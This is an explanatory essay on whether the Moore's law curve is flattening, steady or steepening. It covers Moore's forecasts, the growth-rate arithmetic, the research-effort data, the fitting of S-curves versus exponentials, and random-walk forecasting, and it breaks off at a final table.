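# The shape of the Moore's law curve: is hardware growth slowing, steady or speeding up?

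## What Moore's law says and how growth is measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, now usually given as two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, and it describes a pattern in decades of industrial data, not a law of physics. Growth slows if the interval lengthens, holds steady if it stays the same, and speeds up if it shortens. Data can show which of these has happened, but the answer also depends heavily on what one chooses to count.

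A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and computers calculate and store data by turning very large numbers of them on and off. In the early 1960s, most engineers still bought transistors singly and wired them to other parts by hand, according to Chris Mack's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* in IEEE Spectrum. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts the whole circuit on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers make many copies of a circuit on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it into pieces called dies. A small product holds one die, while a large processor may hold several in a single package, so anyone who quotes transistors "per chip" has to say whether the count covers one die or the whole package.

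### The forecast of 1965

In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who ran Fairchild Semiconductor's research laboratories, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. Chips were expensive then, and the military bought most of them. Moore wanted to persuade readers that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, began with cost. A simple chip costs about the same to make whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and past a certain size the waste from ruined chips outweighs the saving. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number in between. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component then costing a tenth as much.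 He counted resistors, diodes and capacitors as components, as well as transistors. The industry began counting only transistors later, when circuits needed few of the other parts.

The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled each year, and ten more years at that pace would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. Moore calculated that 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, since existing methods could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 500 to the inch and 250,000 to the square inch.

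Moore was more careful about the rate than most retellings suggest. He expected it to continue over the short term and allowed that it might increase. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason why it should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years.

Moore based his forecast on very little data. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that his line started from a single transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959 and ended at a chip of about sixty components that was still in the laboratory, with a few early Fairchild circuits in between. Mack counts five points in all. Moore's vertical axis counted doublings, so the line ran from 2⁰, or one component, in 1959 to 2⁶, or 64, in 1965. From these six years of data, he extended the line ten years to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, in 1975. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, said that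 he "did not expect much precision in this estimate".

Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore first derived the cheapest size of circuit from cost curves and then plotted actual chips, as though the two were the same. Moore's defence was that costs climb so steeply past the minimum that the most complex chip at any time cannot be much more complex than the cheapest one. That seems reasonable for 1965, but it became harder to maintain once different kinds of chip had different costs.

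### The revision of 1975, and the 18 months

Moore's forecast was close. The most complex device he could plot for 1975 was an Intel memory chip with about 32,000 components, half of what he had predicted. In a public conversation that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, he counted this as nine doublings instead of ten.

The record behind that success was less smooth than the plot. Mollick (2006) noticed that Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips for 1965 to 1968. Moore left those years out because no product came near the complexity that manufacturing allowed. His 1975 line tracked the most complex chips that anyone could make, whereas his 1965 line had tracked the chips with the lowest cost per component. Most chips were well below the new line. Tuomi reports that in a version Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent products fell short of the line by a factor of ten, a hundred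 or even a thousand.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, also asked where the growth had come from. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling required a 65,000-fold increase. Moore credited the missing factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning that designers had squeezed out the unused space between components. (Tuomi objects that the chip in question had far fewer than 65,000 components. With the 32,000 that Moore later used, the missing factor is about 50.) The new memory chip had almost no unused space left, so this source of growth was nearly exhausted, and Moore forecast that by the end of the decade complexity would double about every two years.

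Moore predicted that the slowdown would not begin until about 1980 because he knew Intel was developing still denser memory chips. Radiation from the chips' own packaging corrupted the stored data, so Intel dropped them before they reached the market, and the slope changed at once. The two-year rule that people now treat as the normal pace of Moore's law thus began as the forecast of a slowdown. Statisticians call a date when a trend's slope changes a structural break, and this one fell in the mid-1970s.

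The 18-month figure that many people remember appears in neither of Moore's statements. At the event that Microprocessor Report covered, Dave House, who had spent 22 years at Intel, said the figure came from the company's marketing. The number of transistors was doubling every two years, but that didn't help sell processors, so Intel promoted the doubling of processor performance about every 18 months. People then applied that figure to transistors. Moore agreed with this account at the event, and he had already said in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, "I never said 18 months".

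The 18-month version persisted despite the protest. Tuomi found it on Intel's own website in April 2002 and in the chip industry's official technology roadmap for 2001. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, noted that a published chart of Intel processors showed a doubling every 26 months, although its caption implied 18. According to Mack in IEEE Spectrum, memory chips did double their transistors about every 18 months, while processors took about two years.

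### Four quantities under one name

Moore observed in 1995 that "Moore's law" had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper. Four quantities matter most here. Transistor count is the number of transistors on one chip. Transistor density is the number per unit of chip area, usually stated in millions per square millimetre. Cost per transistor is what a manufacturer spends to make one. Performance is the amount of computing a chip does per second. Dividing performance by the price of the hardware gives price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar buys.

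A simple identity ties the first two together:

transistor count = transistor density × chip area

Even careful writers confuse transistor count with transistor density. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) introduces a chart of "transistor density" but defines it as the number of transistors on integrated circuits, which is the count. The distinction matters because a manufacturer can raise the count by making a larger chip at the same density. It can also use higher density to make a smaller, cheaper chip with the same number of transistors.

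Two cases from Intel's history show how far the quantities can diverge. In June 1998 the company introduced a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A couple of months later, as Tuomi recounts, it introduced a version with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory, which Intel had previously placed on separate chips and now built into the processor's die, so the increase did not reflect a sudden advance in manufacturing. In the 486 processor, performance doubled while the transistor count stayed the same. Mollick lists a 1989 model that carried out 20 million instructions per second and a 1991 model, with the same number of transistors, that carried out 41 million.

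Higher density makes each transistor cheaper only if density grows faster than the price of a given area of finished silicon.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the bend of a line

Whichever quantity one picks, the way to measure its growth is the same. Call the quantity N. Its growth rate g is the slope of the natural logarithm of N against time. Between two dates t₁ and t₂ the average growth rate is

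g = ln(N₂ / N₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

and the doubling time T, the time that N takes to double at that rate, is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

Doubling every year means a logarithmic growth rate of 0.69 per year, and doubling every two years means 0.35. These rates differ from ordinary yearly percentages, which can cause confusion. A quantity that doubles every two years, for example, grows by 41% a year. Mollick fitted a curve to the density of 43 memory chips and reported an improvement of 31% per year, or a doubling about every 26 months. Those two figures roughly agree if 0.31 is the logarithmic rate, which gives a doubling time of 27 months. With an ordinary yearly gain of 31%, doubling would take 31 months.

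Small differences in doubling time grow large. Over ten years a quantity multiplies by 2 raised to the power 10/T:

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| 2 years | 5 | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 3⅓ | about 10-fold |

Doubling every 18 months multiplies the total by about 100 per decade, so confusing 18 months with two years produces a threefold error per decade. Tuomi calculated that over four decades, doubling every year gives a total about 100 million times larger than doubling every three years.

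The natural picture for all this is a logarithmic plot, on which equal steps up the vertical axis stand for equal multiplications. The distance from 1 million to 2 million is the same as the distance from 1 billion to 2 billion. The slope of a line on such a plot is the growth rate, and there are three shapes it can take:

- If the growth rate is constant, the line is straight and the doubling time never changes. This is exponential growth.
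- If the growth rate falls, the line bends down and the doubling time lengthens. This is flattening, or subexponential growth.
- If the growth rate rises, the line bends up and the doubling time shortens. This is steepening, or superexponential growth.

A flattening curve still rises, and on a plot with a linear scale it may even appear to accelerate. Suppose the largest chips hold 10 billion transistors in one year, 18 billion two years later and 28 billion two years after that. The two-year gain grows from 8 billion to 10 billion transistors. But the curve is flattening by the definition above, because the growth ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.56, which lengthens the doubling time from about 2.4 years to 3.1.

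Logarithms also turn the identity for the count into a sum: the growth rate of transistor count equals the growth rate of density plus the growth rate of chip area. Moore's 1975 figures make a good worked case, with finer lines and cleverness as the two parts of density:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Multiplied the count by | Growth rate per year | Doubling time on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip area | 20 | 0.187 | 3.7 years |
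| Finer lines | 32 | 0.217 | 3.2 years |
| Cleverness | 100 | 0.288 | 2.4 years |
| All three | 64,000 | 0.692 | 1.0 year |

Without cleverness, the rate drops to 0.404, a doubling time of about 21 months. Moore said in 2005 that the industry had actually kept this pace since 1975. His forecast of a two-year doubling time was a little slow because he had rounded. He later explained that chip area and finer lines had supplied about 60% of the progress, but that he had called it half because he did not trust the data to be more precise than that.

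Because of the same sum, the curves for count and density can have different shapes over the same years. If chips stop getting larger, the count grows more slowly even though density keeps growing at the same rate. The count can also keep growing at its usual rate while density growth slows, if chip size increases faster than before.

The measured growth rate can also depend on how chips are dated, because a chip stays on sale for years. Tuomi gives the example of a 16-kilobit memory chip, which belongs at 1976 if dated by when buyers could first get it, but closer to 1983 if dated by when shipments peaked. A constant delay between the two events would shift the whole line sideways without changing its slope. If the delay changes over the years, however, the two dating methods give different slopes. Dating old chips by one event and new chips by the other can also put a bend in a straight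 line.

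## Is there a reason to expect a fixed doubling time?

Moore forecast a change of slope in 1975, and the slope changed. That is awkward for anyone who treats the doubling time as a constant, though a single change half a century ago could be an exception. The general argument against assuming a fixed rate goes like this:

1. No physical law sets the rate. The curve records what engineers discovered and what companies chose to pay for.
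2. The rate is made of parts, such as the time between generations of manufacturing and the density gained in each, and one part can change without the others.
3. The rate has changed before.
4. So anyone who wants to know the slope has to estimate it from data, and has to allow that the line may bend down, stay straight or bend up.

This conclusion is weak. It means only that no one can rule out a bend beforehand, not that one will happen. Each premise has a good objection, though, and some of the objections are evidence about where the line is likely to go.

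### Economics and the nature of chips

Moore wrote in 2005 that his law "is really about economics". Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who gave the law its name, called it a matter of human belief, because people put effort into what they think is possible. The technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes both men in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, on his site The Technium, and thinks they are only partly right.

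Kelly argues that belief alone does not produce such curves. Battery makers would profit from a self-fulfilling prophecy as much as chipmakers, yet batteries have improved far more slowly. Exponential growth also started before anyone could have aimed for it. The density of magnetic storage began growing exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's forecast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil went back to about 1900 and found that the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys had grown exponentially through five kinds of machine. Kelly concludes that the growth "originates within the technology". A smaller circuit is faster, cheaper and more reliable, so each round of shrinking pays for itself.

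Kelly thinks the rate of improvement could have been different, although he marvels at how straight the line has been. He writes that "while Moore's Law is inevitable in its progression, its slope is not". He thinks that any society with microelectronics would see exponential improvement, at a pace that depends on its economy and its supply of engineers. In a passage from his book that A Thousand Nations (2010) quotes, he guesses that a worldwide Soviet-style economy might have doubled its chips' power every five years.

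His own examples support this. From 1956 to 1991 IBM raised the density of its disk drives by about 25% a year, doubling it roughly every three years. IBM owned the patents and could stay comfortably profitable at that pace. When smaller rivals began improving faster, IBM ordered its engineers to reach 60% a year, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling annually. The cost of sending data over American networks halved every 79 months until deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months once fibre and competition arrived.

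If money sets the slope, we would expect the Great Depression to have slowed the long curve and wartime spending on technology to have sped it up. Matt Ridley asks why neither happened and admits that there is no certain answer. Part of the answer may be that a logarithmic plot covering a century can hide large changes of slope within any one decade. The long curve also tracks price-performance across very different machines, so even if it were perfectly steady, it would not determine the rate for transistors. Its steadiness is also in dispute. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (Friedman and Hanbicki, 2021) describes the long-run growth of technology as superexponential.

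### Roadmaps and rivals

People can hold a rate steady without a physical law behind it if enough of them keep to the same schedule. A new generation of chips needs new optics, new chemicals and new design software, all ready at the same time. In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, began publishing a roadmap of what the industry needed and when. A later international version projected recent trends about fifteen years ahead for hundreds of technical measures and marked how risky each one looked. Moore observed in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the law's pace. In Kelly's essay, Andrew Odlyzko of Bell Laboratories says managers told researchers that they and their 999 colleagues had to double the performance of the company's processors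 in 18 months or lose their jobs.

Mollick finds the same discipline earlier, in the contest between American and Japanese makers of memory chips around 1980. Most American firms were late with the 64-kilobit chip because they were trying out techniques that would also serve the next generation. Japanese firms improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and got to market almost two years sooner. Mollick argues that before foreign competition, the American delay would have postponed the whole generation and slowed the curve. Now a company that tried to advance too far at once risked falling behind and losing its customers.

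This seems to be a strong explanation of why the pace was so regular. It is a poor reason to expect the same pace in future, because people who agree on one schedule can later agree on another. In the 1990s, for example, the American research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a roadmap to make new generations arrive sooner. Moore said of this episode, "We changed the slope," and *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2020) concludes that the effort apparently worked for over a decade.

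Schedules can also lapse. The last international roadmap came out, incomplete, in 2012, and Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then. The two-year cycle of new generations ended in 2014. The loss of the roadmap may have helped end the cycle, or companies may have left the roadmap because they could no longer keep to it. Either way, Friedman and Hanbicki have a point when they object that people extrapolate Moore's law on the assumption that the conditions behind it still hold.

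### How the parts combine

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a node. Nodes have names such as "3 nm", which once referred to a length on the chip and no longer do. In the textbook pattern that Flamm sets out, a new node shrinks the smallest feature by 30% in each direction. The area of a transistor then falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, and density doubles. If a node multiplies density by k and a new node arrives every n years, the doubling time for density is

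T = n × ln 2 / ln k

Both n and k have varied. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that. Flamm calculates from figures Intel gave its shareholders in 2015 that the silicon area used by the average Intel transistor fell by only 38% per node between the 130 nm and 22 nm nodes, so k was about 1.61 instead of 2. The wiring between transistors had become more complex and took up some of the saving.

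| Area per transistor at each node | Density multiplied by | Doubling time with a node every 3 years | Doubling time with a node every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 50% | 2.00 | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Falls by 38% | 1.61 | 4.4 years | 2.9 years |

If a company went from halving the area per transistor every three years to cutting it by 38% every two years, it would release nodes 50% more often, but its density would grow at almost the same rate as before. Counting nodes can therefore give a badly wrong idea of how fast density is growing.

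From the mid-1970s, each three-year node coincided with a new memory chip that held four times as many bits as the last. Finer lines supplied only one of those two doublings, so the other had to come from better cell designs and larger chips.

The parts may not vary independently in practice. An industry that aims for a total growth rate will look for gains in one part when another falls short, which would make the total steadier than any of its parts. Friedman and Hanbicki say that new materials, device designs and circuit tricks have repeatedly kept the law going past its predicted end. This kind of compensation probably did smooth the curve, but nothing made up for the loss of Moore's "cleverness" in the 1970s.

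### A long record of survival

Moore's law has lasted for decades, which is some reason to expect it to continue. Insiders have forecast its end many times, and Kelly lists several forecasts that failed. IBM scientists predicted in 1978, and again in 1988, that it had ten years left. Moore expected the trend to stop at features of 250 nanometres, which the industry passed in 1997.

In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) told circuit engineers about his other mistakes. He had once thought one micron, or 1,000 nanometres, was about as fine as anyone could print, because a line that wide spans only a couple of wavelengths of visible light. When manufacturers switched to ultraviolet light, he moved his limit to a quarter of a micron. By the time of the speech, they were producing chips with 90-nanometre technology. He had also expected features to shrink more slowly over time, but the interval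 between nodes fell from three years to two.

This record is good evidence that chips will keep improving for a while after experts say progress is over, but much weaker evidence about the rate of improvement. IBM's forecasts would have failed just as badly if transistor counts had doubled every three years rather than two. Growth has continued since 1959, but the annual doubling that Moore first described lasted about sixteen years. Not all of the pessimists were wrong, either. Len Jelinek, an industry forecaster, predicted in 2009 that Moore's law would cease to drive chip manufacturing after 2014, which is when the two-year cycle ended.

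### The size of atoms

Even before looking at the data, there is one reason to expect the curve to flatten eventually: chips are made of atoms, which have a fixed size. A silicon atom is about 0.21 nanometres wide, according to Fortune (2024), although the magazine wrongly treats node names as lengths when comparing them with this width. In an interview that Physics World quotes, Moore said the walls ahead of the industry "keep receding", but he named the finite size of atoms and the speed of light as two obstacles he could see no way around.

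The size of atoms constrains the curve only loosely, as a rough calculation shows. A feature 21 nanometres wide is 100 atoms across. Each doubling of density reduces its width by about 30%, so about 13 doublings would shrink it to a single atom. That would take 26 years at two years per doubling, or 39 years at three. Shrinking must stop sooner because a working transistor needs more than one atom, but how much sooner depends on engineering. Engineers can also add transistors without shrinking them, by stacking them in layers.

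Manufacturers have already met an atomic limit on the thickness of the insulating layer inside a transistor. By 2003 the layer had thinned to a couple of nanometres, or a few molecules, and Moore acknowledged that it could not get much thinner. The solution was a different insulator that works as well or better in a thicker layer. An experimental version cut current leakage a hundredfold.

So we can't infer from the size of atoms when the curve will flatten or what shape it will take before then. Density could double on schedule until the last possible generation and then stop, or the doubling time could lengthen over the thirty years before that.

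### The research behind each doubling

If companies keep the growth rate steady by spending on research, it matters how the spending required has changed. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tried to measure this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. Research productivity is the growth rate of transistors per chip divided by that number.

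Bloom and colleagues (2020, *American Economic Review*) found that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or nearly 7% a year. Chips kept improving at about 35% a year over that period, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by a factor of 18. The result contradicts Kelly, who had imagined chips improving exponentially with constant effort.

Bloom and colleagues, however, assumed the 35%, which is a steady doubling every two years, so their finding rests entirely on the spending data. They point out that if growth has in fact slowed, productivity has fallen even more. The rise in research effort is 8-fold if they count only the share of each firm's research estimated from its semiconductor patents, and 26-fold on a broad definition. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that number mostly reflects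 the growth of one company.

What this implies for the slope depends on a model. The one that Bloom and colleagues favour is

g = α × S / A^β

where g is the growth rate, A is the transistor count, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how fast further growth gets harder as A rises. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips. If effort grows at the rate s, the equation implies that g itself changes at the proportional rate s − βg. With g at 0.35, βg is 0.07, and all three shapes follow from what happens to effort:

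- If effort grows by 7% a year, the line stays straight.
- If effort grows more slowly than that, the line bends down.
- If effort grows faster, the line bends up until g reaches a new, higher level at s/β.

Suppose that effort stops growing altogether and stays at its current level. Setting s to zero and solving gives a doubling time that lengthens steadily, by β × ln 2 or about 0.14 years for every year that passes:

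| Years after effort stops growing | Doubling time | Total growth in transistors | Total growth had the slope held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | – | – |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 14-fold | 33-fold |
| 20 | 4.8 years | 80-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 30 | 6.1 years | 290-fold | 36,000-fold |

If effort levels off, growth slows without ever reaching zero, and its rate halves in about 14 years. The halving takes about 21 years with the 8-fold estimate of effort and about 13 with the 26-fold estimate. But effort did not level off in the period the data cover, so nobody has observed this case. The table shows what one plausible equation predicts outside the conditions economists fitted it to.

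### Criticism of the effort measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object first to the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold on the same data, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. This is a fair complaint about Bloom and colleagues' title, but it matters less for the slope, which doesn't depend on how ideas are defined. Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition doesn't matter if one asks only whether constant effort can sustain exponential growth.

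Guzey and colleagues also argue that a few adjustments could erase the 18-fold rise in the research effort behind each doubling. Counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found. If half of that research now goes into products such as sensors and solar cells, the rise is 4-fold. If the best engineers have also moved to software, so that the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise. And if old, bureaucratic firms also take twice as much work to turn an idea into a product, the underlying difficulty has fallen by half. Only the first adjustment rests on measurement, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the effort behind a doubling stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the world had as many researchers of constant quality working on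 Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

If chipmakers lost their best people to software firms, some of the measured fall in research productivity reflects who does the research, and better recruitment could reverse that part. Bloom and colleagues assume that wages correct for differences in talent, since weaker researchers earn less and so add less to total research effort. But pay varies much less than ability does. Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average male graduate earned about $20,500.

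The blog Nintil questioned the mix of firms in the spending data, because Intel dominates the total and several of the other companies do not make the kind of chip that appears on a Moore's law chart. When Nintil recalculated with only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers, effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil compares this to the lowest estimate in the paper, but that estimate covers 43 years rather than 20, so Nintil's figure implies a faster yearly rise, of about 10%. Some of that rise probably reflects TSMC's growth from a small company into a large one.

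Nintil suggests that the growth models are wrong to treat steady progress from steady effort as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly criticizes an early draft, which put the rise in effort at 25-fold. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times denser since 1970, so it is hardly surprising that doubling their density again takes 25 times as many people as the first doubling did. On this view, exponential growth should not be the default. That supports the case against assuming a fixed slope, but it does not cast doubt on the measured rise in effort.

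### Why the three shapes are not equally likely

These arguments do not justify giving flattening, steady growth and steepening a one-in-three chance each. Equal odds are also a claim about the world, and they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If one splits flattening into a gradual bend and a sudden stop, there are four shapes, and each gets a one-in-four chance. A perfectly constant slope has almost no chance, because the growth rate would have to be exactly the same every year. It is more useful to ask whether the doubling time will stay close to its recent value over the period of interest.

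The answer depends on how far ahead one forecasts. Over the next two or three years, the natural guess is that the recent slope will hold, since much of the work on the next chips is already under way. Over several decades, the density curve will most likely flatten, because features cannot shrink below the size of atoms. Holding the slope would also require research effort to keep doubling about every ten years, if Bloom and colleagues are roughly right. Nintil considers it a very remote possibility for now that research spending will take up a large share of the economy, but effort cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. For the curve to steepen, effort would have to grow even faster, or a discovery would have to make further progress easier. The curve for disk drives steepened for about a decade after IBM and its rivals began to spend more, so steepening is quite possible in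 the medium term even if the curve must eventually flatten.

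## Can an S-curve be told from an exponential?

Transistor density will probably flatten eventually, because the size of atoms limits how small transistors can be. But growth toward a ceiling can follow an almost straight line on a logarithmic plot for most of its history, and people usually can't distinguish it from an exponential until it has slowed substantially.

### The logistic curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

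N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the very beginning, and t₀ is the midpoint, the date when N reaches half of K. The growth rate at any moment is

g = r(1 − N/K)

so growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used up. For a curve that starts out doubling every two years:

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate | Years from the midpoint |
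|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2.0 years | 13.3 before |
| 10% | 90% | 2.2 years | 6.3 before |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 20 years | 6.3 after |

On a logistic curve, the growth rate and the level both fall below those of the initial exponential by the share of the ceiling reached. At 10% of the ceiling, both are only 10% lower. A technology could therefore improve a thousandfold, from 0.01% of its ceiling to 10%, while staying within 10% of exponential growth. Chip data are much less precise than that. Moore's 1965 forecast counts as a success even though it was too high by a factor of two. That error is as large as the gap between the two curves at the logistic's midpoint, where the growth rate has already halved.

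Once the slowdown becomes visible, the growth rate falls quickly. The curve in the table takes only about six years to go from 90% of its initial growth rate to 50%, and another six to reach 10%.

Growth can also slow without any ceiling, so showing that a trend is no longer exponential does not show that it has one. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), a study of epidemic curves, includes a model in which the yearly increase is r × N^p. Growth is exponential if p equals 1. If p is between 0 and 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but growth never stops. When research effort is constant, the equation that Bloom and colleagues favour has this form, with p equal to 0.8.

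### Guessing the ceiling from early data

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why forecasts from S-curves so often fail. They write the growth rate as the initial rate times a damping term, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. Forecasters can estimate the initial rate quite well from early data, but they can learn almost nothing about the damping term, because it is close to 1 at that stage wherever the ceiling is.

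In a logistic curve, the damping term falls steadily from the start, which gives at least a faint early signal of the ceiling, but real limits need not work that way. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which the damping term stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Until then, growth is purely exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements could not reveal where the ceiling is.

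People who fit S-curves to early data tend to mistakenly put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production kept rising. In July 2020 researchers used a logistic model to forecast 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times higher.

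The forecaster Theodore Modis, who had fitted thousands of S-curves, is more optimistic. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) he reports that if the data cover half the curve and each point is uncertain by 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence. But a forecaster normally has to estimate how much of the curve the data cover from the same fit. Modis also warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. To compensate, he makes several fits and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

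The same problem arose recently in measuring AI. The research organisation METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

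Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the two scores are not comparable. METR had fitted the logarithm of task length, while Ge and colleagues fitted and scored the length itself, which gives the few longest tasks nearly all the weight. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rival one. METR kept adding models until May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which is otherwise critical of METR's method, reports that the plot still shows an exponential increase.

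### Hardware trends that did bend

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, looked for bends in hardware trends. Their survey, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), responds to Kurzweil's statement that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. They found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but that several other trends were not:

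- Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Makers began putting several processors on one chip, so transistor counts kept rising.
- The price of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, fell steeply between 1980 and 1990 and more slowly after that.
- DRAM, the main memory of a computer, followed an almost exact exponential in capacity per dollar for many years and then slowed.
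- Hard-drive storage became cheaper exponentially for about 30 years. In October 2011 floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories, prices rose, and they were comparatively flat for the next few years.

Clock speed is the most worrying case for a forecaster. The industry's own 2002 roadmap projected growth through 2016, and Kurzweil used that projection in a 2005 book, but actual clock speeds fell far short of it. The engineers who wrote the roadmap knew the technology as well as anyone and were still wrong about the next few years. The abrupt stop looks more like Sandberg and colleagues' example of late damping than like a logistic curve. The hard-drive case is different because past prices could not have been used to predict the flood.

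Muehlhauser and Rieber also think that some of the argument about exponential growth is about what "exponential" means. When Tuomi denied that computing had improved exponentially, he meant that the doubling time had not been constant. Kurzweil replied as though Tuomi thought progress was linear. Kurzweil was using "exponential" much more loosely, for very fast growth that keeps compounding.

### Choosing dates and counting evidence

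Anyone testing for a bend has to choose where the data begin and end, and the choice can settle the result. According to a textbook history that the MIRI survey quotes, the fourfold gain in DRAM capacity every three years lasted for 20 years. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. If the 20 years began in 1978, the average doubling times are:

| Years measured | Average doubling time |
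|---|---|
| 1978–1998 | 1.5 years |
| 1978–2010 | 1.7 years |
| 1998–2010 | 2.4 years |
| 2006–2010 | 4.0 years |

Fitting one straight line to the whole period gives a doubling time close to the original one and misses most of the slowdown. Fitting only the last four years gives a much longer doubling time, but it is based on a single doubling, which might just have been delayed. If the break date is picked by looking at the plot, a standard test designed for a date chosen in advance will exaggerate the evidence for a break, because a random series nearly always appears to bend somewhere.

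The errors in neighbouring years are also correlated. If one year's best chip is unusually dense for its date, next year's probably will be too, because both may come from the same factory process. Fifty yearly points therefore contain much less evidence than fifty independent ones. If the correlation between one year's error and the next is 0.5, the true uncertainty in a fitted slope is about 1.7 times the ordinary regression estimate, so a bend that looks statistically significant may be due to chance.

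### A random walk with drift

Correlated errors may also mean that the industry never makes up for a bad year. The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms, which treats each departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the previous year's value instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks add up, so a few bad years raise the whole later path. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is about

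σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The first remains even with unlimited data, so forecasts always become less accurate further into the future.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the cost histories of 53 improving technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past date, they estimated the drift from the five yearly changes before it and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because successive shocks were correlated. Once they corrected for this, the model matched the errors well. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower on average than forecast, though there were fewer data.

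Their data on transistor costs make a good worked example. The series has 38 yearly values, so m is 37, with a drift of −0.50 and a σ of 0.24. Over ten years the central forecast is a change of −5 in the logarithm, which means that cost falls to 1/148 of its starting value. The formula gives a standard error of 0.24 × √12.7, or 0.86, and the correction for correlated shocks raises it to 1.15. Two standard errors cover about 95% of outcomes, so the true cost could be ten times higher or lower than the central forecast. The same calculation for other horizons gives:

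| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in cost | 95% range | Average halving time within that range |
|---|---|---|---|
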